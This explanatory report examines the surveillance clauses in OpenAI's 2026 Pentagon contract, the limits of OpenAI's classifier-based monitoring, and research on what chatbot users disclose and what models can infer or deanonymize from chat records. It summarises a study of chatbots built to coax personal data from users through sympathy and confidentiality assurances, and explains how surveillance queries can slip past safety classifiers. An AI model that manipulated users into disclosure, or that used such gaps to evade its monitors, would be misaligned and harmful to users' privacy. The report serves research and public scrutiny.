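The department demanded wider use of Claude, and nothing in Lin's account suggests that it also asked for Anthropic's chat records. The surveillance limit would have protected people whose data the government already held or could buy. Hours after the department cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon.

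## The surveillance clauses in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

OpenAI's agreement of 27 February 2026 let the Department of Defense use its models on classified networks. *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly backed Anthropic's refusal only hours before he announced the agreement. By then he had been negotiating for some days. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* cites a New York Times report that Altman contacted Emil Michael, the under secretary, one day after Anthropic received its ultimatum, and that the two sides had a framework within 24 hours.

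OpenAI accepted the "all lawful use" term that Anthropic was resisting, but announced that the agreement ruled out the two uses Anthropic had wanted to prohibit, mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, as well as high-stakes automated decisions. Jeremy Lewin, a senior US official quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, wrote that the contract referred to "certain existing legal authorities" and some agreed safety mechanisms, and that Anthropic had rejected the same compromise. If he was right, the department had agreed more to a description of the law than to a new restriction.

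### The February text and the March additions

The February surveillance clauses in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allow the department to use the models "for all lawful purposes". In intelligence work, the department must follow a list of laws and orders when handling private information, and it may not use the models for "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information.

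Critics quickly found gaps in the agreement's wording. A ban on unconstrained monitoring seems to permit monitoring with some constraints. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the term "private information" was also too narrow, because it would have left out location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. Some users cancelled their ChatGPT accounts and switched to Claude, which rose to the top of Apple's App Store. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*.

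Altman went back to Michael to rework the contract, and told his staff that the rushed announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March OpenAI published two more clauses. Under the first, the department may not "intentionally" use the models for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. In the second, the department states its understanding that this restriction prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

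OpenAI has published these extracts but not the contract. When Axios reported the additions, the two sides had not formally signed them. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* reports that Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, promised a fuller explanation of the terms and then told a user on X that she was not obliged to share contract language. The contract papers the government later released in a freedom of information lawsuit include an amendment dated 27 February. No signed copy of the March wording appears to be public, although OpenAI told The Intercept in September that the signed agreement reflected all three of the company's limits.

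Any reading of the published extracts is provisional, because the missing pages could change their meaning. Contracts often define a term or weaken a promise many pages after it first appears. Alan Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clarify the matter only by releasing the contract.

### Surveillance that the law allows

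A promise to obey the law is not enough to prevent mass surveillance of Americans, because the law does not clearly prohibit it. Government agencies believe they can lawfully buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to demand. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, thinks these purchases were central to the department's dispute with Anthropic.

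Apps, websites and shops sell the data to brokers, who resell it. The usual argument for the purchases is that the Fourth Amendment restricts searches, and an agency isn't conducting a search when it buys data that any company could buy. *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling on phone location records, made that argument harder to defend. But Laperruque points out that the government has never published its legal reasoning on the purchases and no independent court has ruled on them.

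The Department of Defense already buys commercial data about Americans. Besides the NSA's purchases of internet records, the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought phone location data and used it to track Americans' movements without a warrant. US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. When asked whether the contract would let the department analyze commercially available data at scale, Mulligan replied that the department had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept called this false, citing a declassified 2022 report in which the office that oversees the intelligence agencies described such purchases. Senator Ron Wyden, who had exposed several of the programmes, told the outlet that the department had bought and analyzed Americans' data for years.

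Language models make such data much more useful. Suppose the department buys three datasets that happen to include Ruth Kessler, a nurse in Ohio.

- A weather app's records list where phones have been and which internet connections they used. One phone, with no name attached, spends its nights at a house on Alder Street and most days at a hospital. On Thursday evenings it spends an hour at a church hall.
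- An advertising company's records list the web pages opened from each home internet connection. Someone on one connection has read about opioid withdrawal and about how nursing boards discipline their members.
- A marketing list gives Kessler's name, age, job and address on Alder Street.

The phone might belong to a hospital porter who sings in a choir. The web pages show only that somebody is worried about drugs, and the marketing list contains little that a neighbour wouldn't know. But the address connects the phone to Kessler, and the internet connection links her phone to the web pages. A model with access to the church's online calendar could also find that a support group for addicts meets in the hall on Thursdays. It might report that Ruth Kessler, 41, is probably addicted to opioids, attends a weekly support group and fears losing her licence.

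None of the three datasets contains that statement, and it may be false. Kessler may be driving her brother to the meetings and reading on his behalf. The model would produce an equally fluent report whether or not the statement was true.

Ordinary database software could have matched the addresses years ago. The expensive part was having someone read the web pages, look up the hall and write down what it all seemed to mean. If that took four hours per person, covering a city of 300,000 would take one analyst 1.2 million hours, or about 600 years of full-time work. If a model could do it for five cents a person, covering the city would cost $15,000, and an agency could afford to examine everyone instead of only the people it already suspected.

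### Reading the March clauses

The opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", could strengthen the ban or make it meaningless. OpenAI treats the law and the ban as separate layers of protection. It also says that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, and that the contract refers to surveillance laws "as they exist today", so loosening those laws later would not loosen the contract. The published wording only partly supports this last point. It dates the department's directive on autonomous weapons but does not tie the surveillance laws to any date. The unpublished pages may contain a clause that does.

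Critics fear that the clause bars using the model for domestic surveillance only where the law already forbids such surveillance, in which case it would add nothing to "all lawful purposes". The Intercept observed that the government claims to have followed applicable law in all its surveillance programmes. Laperruque gives examples involving legal authorities that OpenAI's contract cites. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade. It also relied on Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence work that the February clause mentions, for programmes that gathered data on millions of people.

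Some of the legal reasoning behind such programmes has been secret and flawed. In 2001 Justice Department lawyers wrote memos defending dragnet surveillance of Americans, and officials treated them as law until the government revoked them as unsound. Laperruque asks how OpenAI would respond to a legal theory that neither the public nor a court had examined. Freezing the law as it stands today would not resolve his concern, because the government interprets today's law as permitting the purchases.

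The word "intentionally" has an innocent purpose, because without it the department might break the contract whenever an officer asked about a smuggling ring abroad and the model's answer named an American. The Decoder read the additions as barring the department from using the models to surveil citizens even indirectly, by analyzing data it had bought. But a former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that "intentionally" was a "get out of jail free card".

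The Intercept connected the word with what intelligence agencies call incidental collection, in which an agency targets foreigners and gathers Americans' data along the way. The agency may know this will happen and still not count it as intentional. In 2013 Wyden asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added, "Not wittingly." A few months later, documents Snowden leaked showed that the NSA did so routinely. The prayer app raises the same problem. Laperruque calculates that if only 1% of its users were American, the military acquired the locations of nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them.

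The phrase "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" looks broader, since the clause covers the "use" of purchased data as well as its procurement. Laperruque finds this encouraging but warns that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean only collecting data, not searching data it already holds. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, likewise doubted that the department would consider it surveillance for a model to compile dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson is not a disinterested critic, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but the government's history of using the word narrowly does not depend on his testimony.

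"Tracking" and "monitoring" might fill the gap, but the published text does not define them. A government lawyer could argue that both mean watching someone over time, and that asking once who visited a certain clinic last Friday is neither. The clause also records what "the Department understands" the ban to cover instead of prohibiting those things directly. The department would have trouble disowning an understanding it had signed, but its lawyers could still argue over the wording.

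The main question about "U.S. persons and nationals" is whom the phrase covers. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, US persons include citizens and lawful permanent residents. "Nationals" adds a small group of non-citizens, mostly people born in American Samoa. OpenAI reads the phrase protectively, as covering the people a ban on domestic surveillance is meant to protect. Read strictly, it excludes foreign students, people on work visas and undocumented immigrants, even those who have lived in the United States for years. The Fourth Amendment protects many of them, but it has not stopped the data purchases. Neither clause protects foreigners abroad, who make up most of the world's population. Purchased datasets also don't usually indicate who is a US person, so a model sorting through phone data from a border town could not reliably exclude Americans.

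The bar on commercially acquired data is the most valuable addition. Altman said he had wanted to make the protection of Americans "especially clear" on this point, and the clause, read naturally, forbids an officer from asking for the report on Ruth Kessler. The department could argue that location records are not "personal or identifiable", because brokers often sell them without names. That argument would be weak for Kessler's phone, since anyone who sees where it is kept overnight can work out whose it is.

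A bigger weakness is that the clause bars the use of purchased data only as a means of deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, and it is unclear what those words cover. Laperruque asks whether the department could use a model to map travel patterns across parts of the border that the government has declared military zones, to profile visitors to certain websites, or to run threat assessments when it deploys troops to American cities. The published text does not settle any of these cases.

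OpenAI's clauses would probably prevent the department from deliberately using the company's models to investigate a particular American with purchased data, because the plain words of the contract forbid it. The clauses offer much less protection when the department analyzes a whole population without targeting any individual at the start, which is closer to what most people mean by mass surveillance.

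### The exclusion of intelligence agencies

OpenAI also announced on 2 March that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. These agencies also include the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and maps. The exclusion may be a stronger safeguard than the clauses, because it depends on who is using the model rather than what they intend.

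The exclusion does not appear in the contract language OpenAI has published. Carson told The Intercept that he didn't believe it was in the contract, because it would keep intelligence analysts from using the models during a war with Iran. Rozenshtein argued that a real restriction would be in the contract, not in a tweet. If the contract does contain the exclusion, OpenAI could show this by publishing the sentence or two that state it.

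Even a binding exclusion would have gaps. Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer app's data, is a military command, not an intelligence agency, so the exclusion might not apply to it. Laperruque asks whether intelligence staff in a joint task force could use the models, and whether an excluded agency could have another part of the department run a task for it. Poulson pointed out that OpenAI had an active training contract with US Cyber Command when it announced the exclusion. Cyber Command is formally separate from the NSA, so the contract did not contradict the announcement, but the two work closely together.

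The exclusion would also be easy to lift. OpenAI's announcement mentioned "a new agreement", while Altman described "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract. OpenAI and the department could make either change without asking Congress or a court, and perhaps without telling the public. Mulligan wrote that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place". According to The Decoder, Brown wanted democratic institutions to settle the rules before intelligence agencies got access.

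Neither OpenAI nor the NSA had announced such an agreement by early December 2026. In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking to developers about getting "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. He named no companies, and said that people would always check the models' output for compliance with the law. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the talks concerned the government's voluntary programme for testing new models, in which the NSA has a key role. If OpenAI gave the NSA a model to test for dangerous hacking skills, that would differ from letting analysts use it on intercepted messages, though the agency would have access to the model in both cases.

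In September the NSA's cybersecurity chief described the second kind of use, saying AI could speed up work that takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves*). OpenAI's models could conceivably reach intelligence staff through a contractor. In June the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton announced a partnership with OpenAI to speed up the use of AI in defence and intelligence operations (ExecutiveBiz, *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI*). The announcement did not name the NSA as a user.

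One company's exclusion of an agency also does little to stop that agency from using another company's model. The NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos by April, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*.

### Who would notice a breach

OpenAI bases its confidence on the deployment setup as well as the agreement's wording. The department uses the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs what it calls its safety stack. This combines training the models to refuse certain requests with classifiers, programs that check requests and replies for signs of prohibited use. Engineers with security clearances help government staff use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says this setup lets it "independently verify" that the department respects its limits.

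The cloud requirement limits weapons more than surveillance. A drone that loses its connection cannot use a model in a data centre, but an analyst studying purchased records can work through the cloud. OpenAI cites cloud-only deployment when explaining why the department cannot use its models in autonomous weapons, but not in its equivalent answer on mass surveillance.

Classifiers can catch blatant requests, such as an instruction to list every Muslim in Ohio. They would have more trouble when an analyst uploads a table of phone numbers and places and asks which ones recur. The table might describe smugglers in Yemen or churchgoers in Toledo, and it might have been bought from a broker or obtained under a court-approved order. The classifier processes only the text, but the contract's limits depend on where the data came from, whom it describes and what the user intends.

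Human staff could ask such questions, but they are far too few to watch a department with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees. The unredacted text of the February amendment assigns the engineers who work alongside military units to help government employees set up and use the system. Any power to inspect how the department uses the system may be in the redacted "System Oversight" section. The documents The Intercept obtained on Google's and xAI's equivalent agreements contain no such section.

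OpenAI might also find it hard to act on a breach. The contract permits all lawful uses, and OpenAI claims full control over its safety stack, but the published text does not specify whether that permission or OpenAI's control prevails if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. Altman reportedly told employees that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the department used the contract. The department had proposed "minimal refusal rates" in a draft that OpenAI says was rejected, so it evidently cared how often the models would refuse requests.

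OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department broke it. Ordinary federal contracts rarely let a supplier terminate over a government breach, but the more flexible kind of agreement OpenAI signed in 2025 allows that right to be negotiated. OpenAI has not published its termination clause. OpenAI also knows that a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk partly because Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training, and OpenAI's safety stack depends on a similar ability.

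No outside body has publicly checked whether the department is keeping to the clauses. OpenAI itself carries out the verification it calls independent, and it earns money from the contract. Its cleared staff could not freely tell the public about a classified breach. TechRadar quoted Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, as saying that technical design and policy had made the effects of military AI very hard to study.

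OpenAI has acknowledged some of this. In July, its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) called for AI to be deployed in ways that reinforce democratic accountability. The principles published with it state that the company "is not a government oversight body", and Broadband Breakfast reported that they apply to its existing work with the Pentagon. *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* describes a programme OpenAI launched in August to give oversight bodies training, tools and expertise. The programme could help a congressional committee or an inspector general ask better questions, but it does not give them the contract or the usage logs. A sceptic might also prefer that overseers learn about OpenAI's products from someone other than OpenAI.

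### ChatGPT users' records

These clauses govern what the Department of Defense does with OpenAI's models, and none of the published text concerns government requests for ChatGPT users' records. The agreement binds only the department, so it does not restrict the FBI or local police.

An Army intelligence officer who asked OpenAI's model to profile Ruth Kessler from purchased data would probably be breaking the contract. But the contract would be irrelevant if a detective with a warrant asked OpenAI for everything Kessler had typed into ChatGPT about her brother.

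## What people tell chatbots and what can be inferred from it

Purchased data suggested that Ruth Kessler, the invented nurse in Ohio, was addicted to opioids. Her ChatGPT chats might show that her brother was the one addicted. They might also show how his addiction started, who else knew and how she was coping, which a data broker is unlikely to know.

Some privacy researchers think conversations with chatbots are an unusually rich source of personal data because people reveal a great deal about themselves, including their reasons and feelings. Chatbots can also ask follow-up questions and remember earlier sessions, and a model can read the resulting records far faster than a person can. The evidence is good for some of these points and thin for others.

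### What people disclose

The most detailed evidence comes from ChatGPT users who gave researchers their chat histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied 300 regular users, half in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. Each had held at least 100 conversations and been active for at least 90 days. They requested their data from OpenAI and shared it for a small payment. Most of the conversations took place before the study began, so the users had little chance to censor themselves for the researchers. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to label about 135,000 conversations from January 2023 to October 2025.

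Participants disclosed personal data in 35% of the conversations, or roughly 160 conversations per participant. The most common kinds were locations, details about family and friends, health, business projects, and personal views and feelings. Some of these disclosures are probably trivial, since a location may just be the city where someone wants a restaurant. But health was the most common topic, at 10% of conversations, and about half of the health conversations contained personal data. Users asked about medication doses, symptoms and possible diagnoses. Finance made up another 9% of conversations and mental health 6%.

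Ordinary office tasks led to as much disclosure as health did. More than half of the conversations about job searches and drafting emails contained personal data, because it is hard to get help with a CV without pasting it in. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students use an imitation of ChatGPT to summarize documents and write emails. The documents contained names, addresses and other sensitive details. The students showed little concern about privacy until a warning panel flagged the details, then took more care. They might have been more careful from the start if the details had been their own.

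Disclosure also grew over time. Early in the period that Karnam and colleagues studied, 60% to 70% of participants disclosed personal data. The share rose after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and eventually passed 90%. Participants also disclosed more kinds of data. A standard index of variety rose from about 1.2 in 2023 to 1.8, which is like going from three equally common kinds to six if the researchers used natural logarithms. The researchers suggest that users came to trust ChatGPT more, but heavier use could explain part of the rise, because someone who chats more often has more chances to mention something personal.

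These figures probably don't describe the average user. Heavy ChatGPT users have more to disclose, which pushes the numbers up. But someone hiding an affair or a crime is unlikely to sell a chat history for $5, so the study may have missed the most sensitive conversations. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, GPT-4o's labels for personal data were right only 79% of the time. The study is better evidence that disclosure is common and growing among regular users than of its exact rate.

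### Why people confide and what they hold back

People disclosed most when they treated ChatGPT as a companion. More than 35% of those exchanges contained personal data, compared with 18% to 20% when people used it as an adviser or an assistant. But 43% of companion conversations were role-play, so some of the personal data in them may belong to invented characters. Companion conversations were more common by voice than by text.

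Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots such as Replika, which companies design to behave like a friend or partner. Users valued a listener who was always available and would not judge them, and several were more willing to seek support from the chatbot than from people they knew. One found it easier to tell Replika about problems "because she's just a bot". Others were more guarded, including one who shared secrets about relationships and sex, but only those in the "medium range".

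People's willingness to share information with chatbots also depends on the topic. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in the United States who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. About half lived in states that banned abortion. Most were willing to share details of their health in return for useful answers, but they were much more cautious about abortion. Their worries included government surveillance and prosecution, yet few took any precautions beyond sharing less or deleting data.

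These are small interview studies, so they can explain why people confide in chatbots but can't show how many do. They also suggest that chat histories may be least complete on the subjects prosecutors care about most. For example, a person who freely asks a chatbot about contraception may avoid asking about an illegal abortion.

### How much a chatbot can draw out

Unlike a diary, a chatbot can ask follow-up questions. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) used a randomized experiment with 502 people to test how much difference this makes. Each person talked to one of twelve chatbots, which combined four designs with three models. The researchers initially told participants only that the study was about their experience of using a chatbot.

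One design was an ordinary chatbot, which rarely asked for personal data and obtained almost none. A second asked for it openly throughout the conversation. A third was meant to answer the user's request before asking for personal data. The fourth offered sympathy, stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality when it asked.

All three designs that sought personal data obtained significantly more of it than the ordinary chatbot. The two less sympathetic ones got the most, but users found them intrusive and often gave false answers. One participant complained of feeling "interrogated". The sympathetic chatbot got less data, but users trusted it about as much as the ordinary one and rarely lied to it. The researchers could confirm that 40 people had given false data by checking their answers against recruitment records and looking for obvious inventions. Of those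 40, 33 had talked to one of the two less sympathetic designs, four to the sympathetic one and three to the ordinary one.

The researchers also asked for the data on a form before the conversation, offering a more personal chat in return. Only 24% of people disclosed anything on the form, compared with more than 90% of those who used a chatbot that sought personal data. People also told these chatbots fuller, more personal stories.

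The experiment is strong evidence that design alone can change what people disclose, because participants were randomly assigned to chatbots. It is weaker evidence about intimate secrets, because participants most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health or income. No one has shown that OpenAI or its main competitors design their chatbots to extract personal data.

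However, their chatbots ask more questions than they used to. Karnam and colleagues found that users took up a suggestion or follow-up question from ChatGPT in about 11% of conversations before GPT-4o and almost 50% afterwards. About 60% of the conversations in which users followed such a prompt contained personal data, compared with about 40% of those in which they ignored one. The prompts may have caused some of the extra disclosure, but longer conversations also give users more chances both to follow a suggestion and to mention something personal.

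### What ChatGPT remembers

Many chatbots now have a memory, which stores facts from one conversation for use in later ones. Someone who wanted a picture of a user's life would find some of it already compiled there, instead of having to assemble it all from hundreds of separate chats.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the memories ChatGPT had saved about 80 of the people who had donated their chat histories. It found 2,050 entries belonging to 65 of them, or about 32 per person, which can be read in several minutes. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the entries without the user explicitly asking. OpenAI's policy allows ChatGPT to save useful information unasked, but it is not supposed to save sensitive details, such as those about health, unless the user asks.

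In practice, according to the study, 28% of the saved entries contained personal data, and 35% of participants with any entries had at least one containing health information. About half of all entries recorded something psychological, most often what the user wanted. One noted a fear of failure over career decisions, and another that a user relied on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. The percentages are approximate because the researchers again used GPT-4o for the labelling, and it agreed with human judges on personal data only 74% of the time.

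The entries were mostly faithful to the conversations. GPT-4o classified 77% of them as repeating or paraphrasing what the user had said and another 14% as following logically from it. It found weak or no support for the remaining 9%. For example, when a user asked for bands like Nirvana, the chatbot recorded "User likes Nirvana", a reasonable guess but not something the user had said.

A memory entry can match the conversation and still be false about the person. One user asked ChatGPT to change somebody's occupation to something "more interesting", and the memory recorded that the person was now a creative director at a sustainable fashion brand. The person was probably a character in a story, but someone who read the entry without the conversation might not realize this.

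### One conversation about Kessler's brother

Suppose Ruth Kessler tells ChatGPT, "My brother's a nurse like me and he's been off the pills for five weeks. I drive him to his group on Thursdays. How do I help without nagging him?" ChatGPT gives advice and asks who is supporting her. "Nobody, really," she replies. "Mom and Dad don't know, and since Mark left in March it's just me and the kids. I've already swapped two night shifts for this." ChatGPT offers to draft a message to her manager. She accepts and adds, "Don't mention my brother. Say I have a medical appointment."

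Kessler has disclosed these things:

- Her brother is a nurse, stopped taking pills five weeks ago and goes to a group on Thursdays.
- She drives him there, and their parents don't know.
- Mark left in March, and she lives with her children.
- She has swapped two night shifts and wants to hide the reason from her manager.

A model could infer more, with varying degrees of support:

- Mark was probably her husband or partner.
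- Her brother was probably addicted to the pills.
- Kessler may be lonely and close to exhaustion.
- She may be short of money now that she is raising the children alone.
- Her brother may have stolen the pills from a hospital.

The guess about Mark is fairly safe. The one about money is plausible, but nothing in the chat supports it directly. The suggestion of theft is much weaker, because many addictions begin with a prescription. A model might still suggest it, since nurses can get hold of drugs, and an investigator might treat it as a lead. That would make a suspect of a man who had never used the chatbot and did not know that his sister had written about him.

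ChatGPT's question about who was supporting Kessler was kind, but it also led her to share the details about her parents, Mark and the children. Without it, she might have taken the advice and ended the chat.

The chat can also be misleading if taken literally, because people sometimes describe an embarrassing problem as a friend's or a relative's. Kessler may have no brother in recovery and be describing herself, in which case the purchased data was right after all. Her words can't settle the matter, but location records might, by showing whether a second phone travelled with hers on Thursdays.

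### What a model can infer

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gave the first extensive evidence that language models could infer personal traits from ordinary text. The researchers gave models real Reddit profiles and asked them to guess traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right up to 95% of the time. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human investigators and worked 240 times as fast. Removing identifying details from the text did not reliably prevent these inferences.

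Reddit users write for strangers, so the results might not carry over to chats. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that inferred things users had not stated from their own ChatGPT histories, such as an ongoing illness behind a request for help with a sick-leave email. Eighteen regular users then rated 215 of the inferences. They had picked about half of these themselves, and the tool had picked the rest as especially sensitive.

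The users rated 77% of the inferences as accurate and 7% as neither accurate nor inaccurate, which leaves about 16% that they thought were wrong. Among the errors, the tool treated a detail in a pasted job description as a fact about the applicant, attached another person's name to a user, and described a single request as a habit. The 77% figure may be too high, because people tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves, and "may feel work pressure while sick" would fit almost anyone.

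Fourteen of the 18 users were uncomfortable with at least one inference about them. One was shocked that the tool had worked out she might be socially isolated. Overall, the users were more curious than upset. They minded the chatbot company having the inferences much less than advertisers or other apps having them. The researchers did not ask how users would feel about a government having them.

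*Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) found that the accuracy of models' inferences about users depended more on what the conversations contained than on how often people used the chatbot. Someone who uses a chatbot once after a divorce may therefore reveal more than someone who uses it every day to fix spreadsheets. In the study, when the models had to stick to facts, they gave no answer for name, gender or economic status about a third of the time.

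Inference can also identify who wrote anonymous text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each user's posts and access to the web. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers caution that people who link to their real identity are easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

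They also tried the method on text closer to chatbot conversations. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of interviews in which an AI system asked 125 scientists about their work. The researchers selected 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and the agent appeared to identify nine of them correctly and two wrongly. The researchers could not fully verify the matches, and scientists are easy to identify because they publish what they work on. Still, the result suggests that deleting names from chats may not make the chats anonymous.

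There is therefore strong evidence that language models can read many users' chat histories quickly. The average donor in the study by Karnam and colleagues had about 2,750 exchanges with ChatGPT. A person who spent a minute on each would need 46 hours to read one user's history, and a model could do it in minutes. There is less evidence that models' inferences are accurate, because few researchers have tested them against facts about real chatbot users. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, calculated that only 5.8% of published work on privacy and language models dealt with this kind of indirect inference.

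### What chatbot sites send to other companies

Companies other than the one that runs a chatbot sometimes also have a record of a conversation. Many websites contain trackers, pieces of code that send information about visitors to other companies for advertising or for analyzing how people use the site.

In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) examined the websites of 20 popular chatbots. They opened a test account on each, typed "pregnancy test near me" and recorded what the site sent to outside companies. Seventeen sites sent something to at least one company, and fifteen sent the conversation's web address or a code identifying the conversation. A company can use either to link other information to the same chat. The address or code doesn't reveal what the user wrote unless the address is public, in which case anyone who has it can open the conversation.

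Three smaller services, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from the prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, which records what appears on a visitor's screen so that the site's owner can replay it. The recordings also included the user's name and email address. All three services name some outside companies in their privacy policies, but none mentions Clarity.

The leading companies did better. The researchers did not find ChatGPT sending the text of the prompt to any outside company. Google's Gemini contacted no outside companies, although it sent data to Google's own analytics service. As soon as the page loaded, Claude's site sent the user's name and email address to Intercom, which provides its customer-support window. It also sent the page's title, which contained a word from the prompt. Anthropic's privacy policy lists many of the companies that receive data.

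Each recipient is another place where a government can look for records. The study did not follow the data beyond the first recipient, so it does not show that anyone resold it or that any agency obtained it. The researchers tested only websites, not phone apps, and mostly with a single prompt. Users can protect themselves fairly easily where a private mode exists, because none of the seven services that offered one sent conversation text or identifying details to outside companies while it was on.

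### Chat compared with other records

No published study appears to have compared the same people's chats with their searches, emails, movements and social media. The people Kaleva and colleagues interviewed thought chatbots posed greater privacy risks than search engines, period-tracking apps or social media, mainly because of how much data chatbots collect. Their opinions don't establish what the records contain, so the ratings in this table are judgements based on how people produce each kind of record.

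| Record | Intimacy | Coverage | Accuracy | Ease of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | High, often with reasons and feelings | Only what the user brings up | Mixed, because of fiction, errors and other people's problems | Hard without other records |
| Searches | High, but with little explanation | Broad for most internet users | Good on what someone looked up, poor on why | Hard without other records |
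| Emails | Varies with the recipient | Work, money, travel and family, often over many years | Fairly good, since they include receipts and replies | Fairly easy, since the other party has a copy |
| Phone location | Indirect, but can be severe | Nearly continuous while the phone is on | Good on where the phone was, poor on why | Easy to check against cameras, payments and other phones |
| Social media | Lower in public posts, higher in private messages | What users choose to show, and whom they know | Often flattering | Fairly easy, since other people see it |

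Search is the closest comparison to chat. Jazlan and colleagues point out that both can show what a person is actively looking for, but that chats often contain more personal context. Kessler's search history might include "opioid withdrawal how long". In her chat, she names the person she is worried about and describes what she has done to help and what she is hiding from her manager. The difference is smaller when people use a chatbot like a search engine, typing a few words and leaving.

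Emails can be just as intimate as chatbot conversations, and they are usually better evidence. Kessler might write to a friend about her brother, but she would choose her words with the friend in mind. The friend would also have a copy and could contradict her. Her inbox probably also contains things she would never think to tell a chatbot, such as her pay slips and a letter from her lawyer.

Social media shows who knows whom, which chats reveal only if a user mentions it. Most people are careful about what they post because others will see it, so an investigator might learn nothing from a happy photograph from February about why Mark left in March. But the Hacker News results show that even posts written for strangers can reveal a person's identity.

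Location data is the strongest alternative to chat logs, particularly for identifying people. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. An investigator still needs an address or some other record to attach a name, but that is often easy. Phones also record their position automatically. Kessler can leave her brother out of a chat, but if she drives him to a meeting, she can't easily keep the trip out of her phone's location records.

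Phone location data is also harder to fake than what people tell a chatbot. People can lie to a chatbot, write a novel with it or ask on behalf of a neighbour, and the text may look the same in each case. Location data can be misleading if the phone's owner lends it to someone or leaves it at home, but an investigator can often check the phone's movements against camera footage or card payments.

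Chats are poor evidence, and a government that relied on them would often be wrong, but a false inference can harm a user more than a true one. If an agency wrongly concluded from a character's words in a user's short story that the user was planning an attack, it could search or question the user. Some of the inferences that Monteiro and colleagues tested would be harmful in the wrong hands because they were accurate. One user was uneasy about an accurate inference from legal records connected with gender identity, given the political climate.

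Chats are most useful for learning what someone wants, fears or intends, and why. They can contain plans the user has not acted on and worries the user has told nobody else, and a model can summarize years of chats cheaply. Other sources are better for establishing who someone is, where they were or whether their account is true. A detective could better establish whether Kessler was at the church hall last Thursday from her phone's location, but her chats would be more useful for finding out why she went, if she had told ChatGPT the truth.

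## The ChatGPT warrant and government requests for chat records

Police can get only the chats that OpenAI still has. If a user deleted a chat two months ago, a warrant for it will usually produce nothing. For more than four months in 2025, however, a court barred OpenAI from deleting chats because of a lawsuit that didn't involve most of the people who wrote them.

### The order to keep deleted chats

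The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. They suspected that some users had got ChatGPT to reproduce their articles and then deleted the chats, destroying evidence. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep what it would otherwise delete. Lubbe and Epstein (2025), in *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy, but the Conversations Lack Privacy*, noted that the order overrode the company's own privacy policies.

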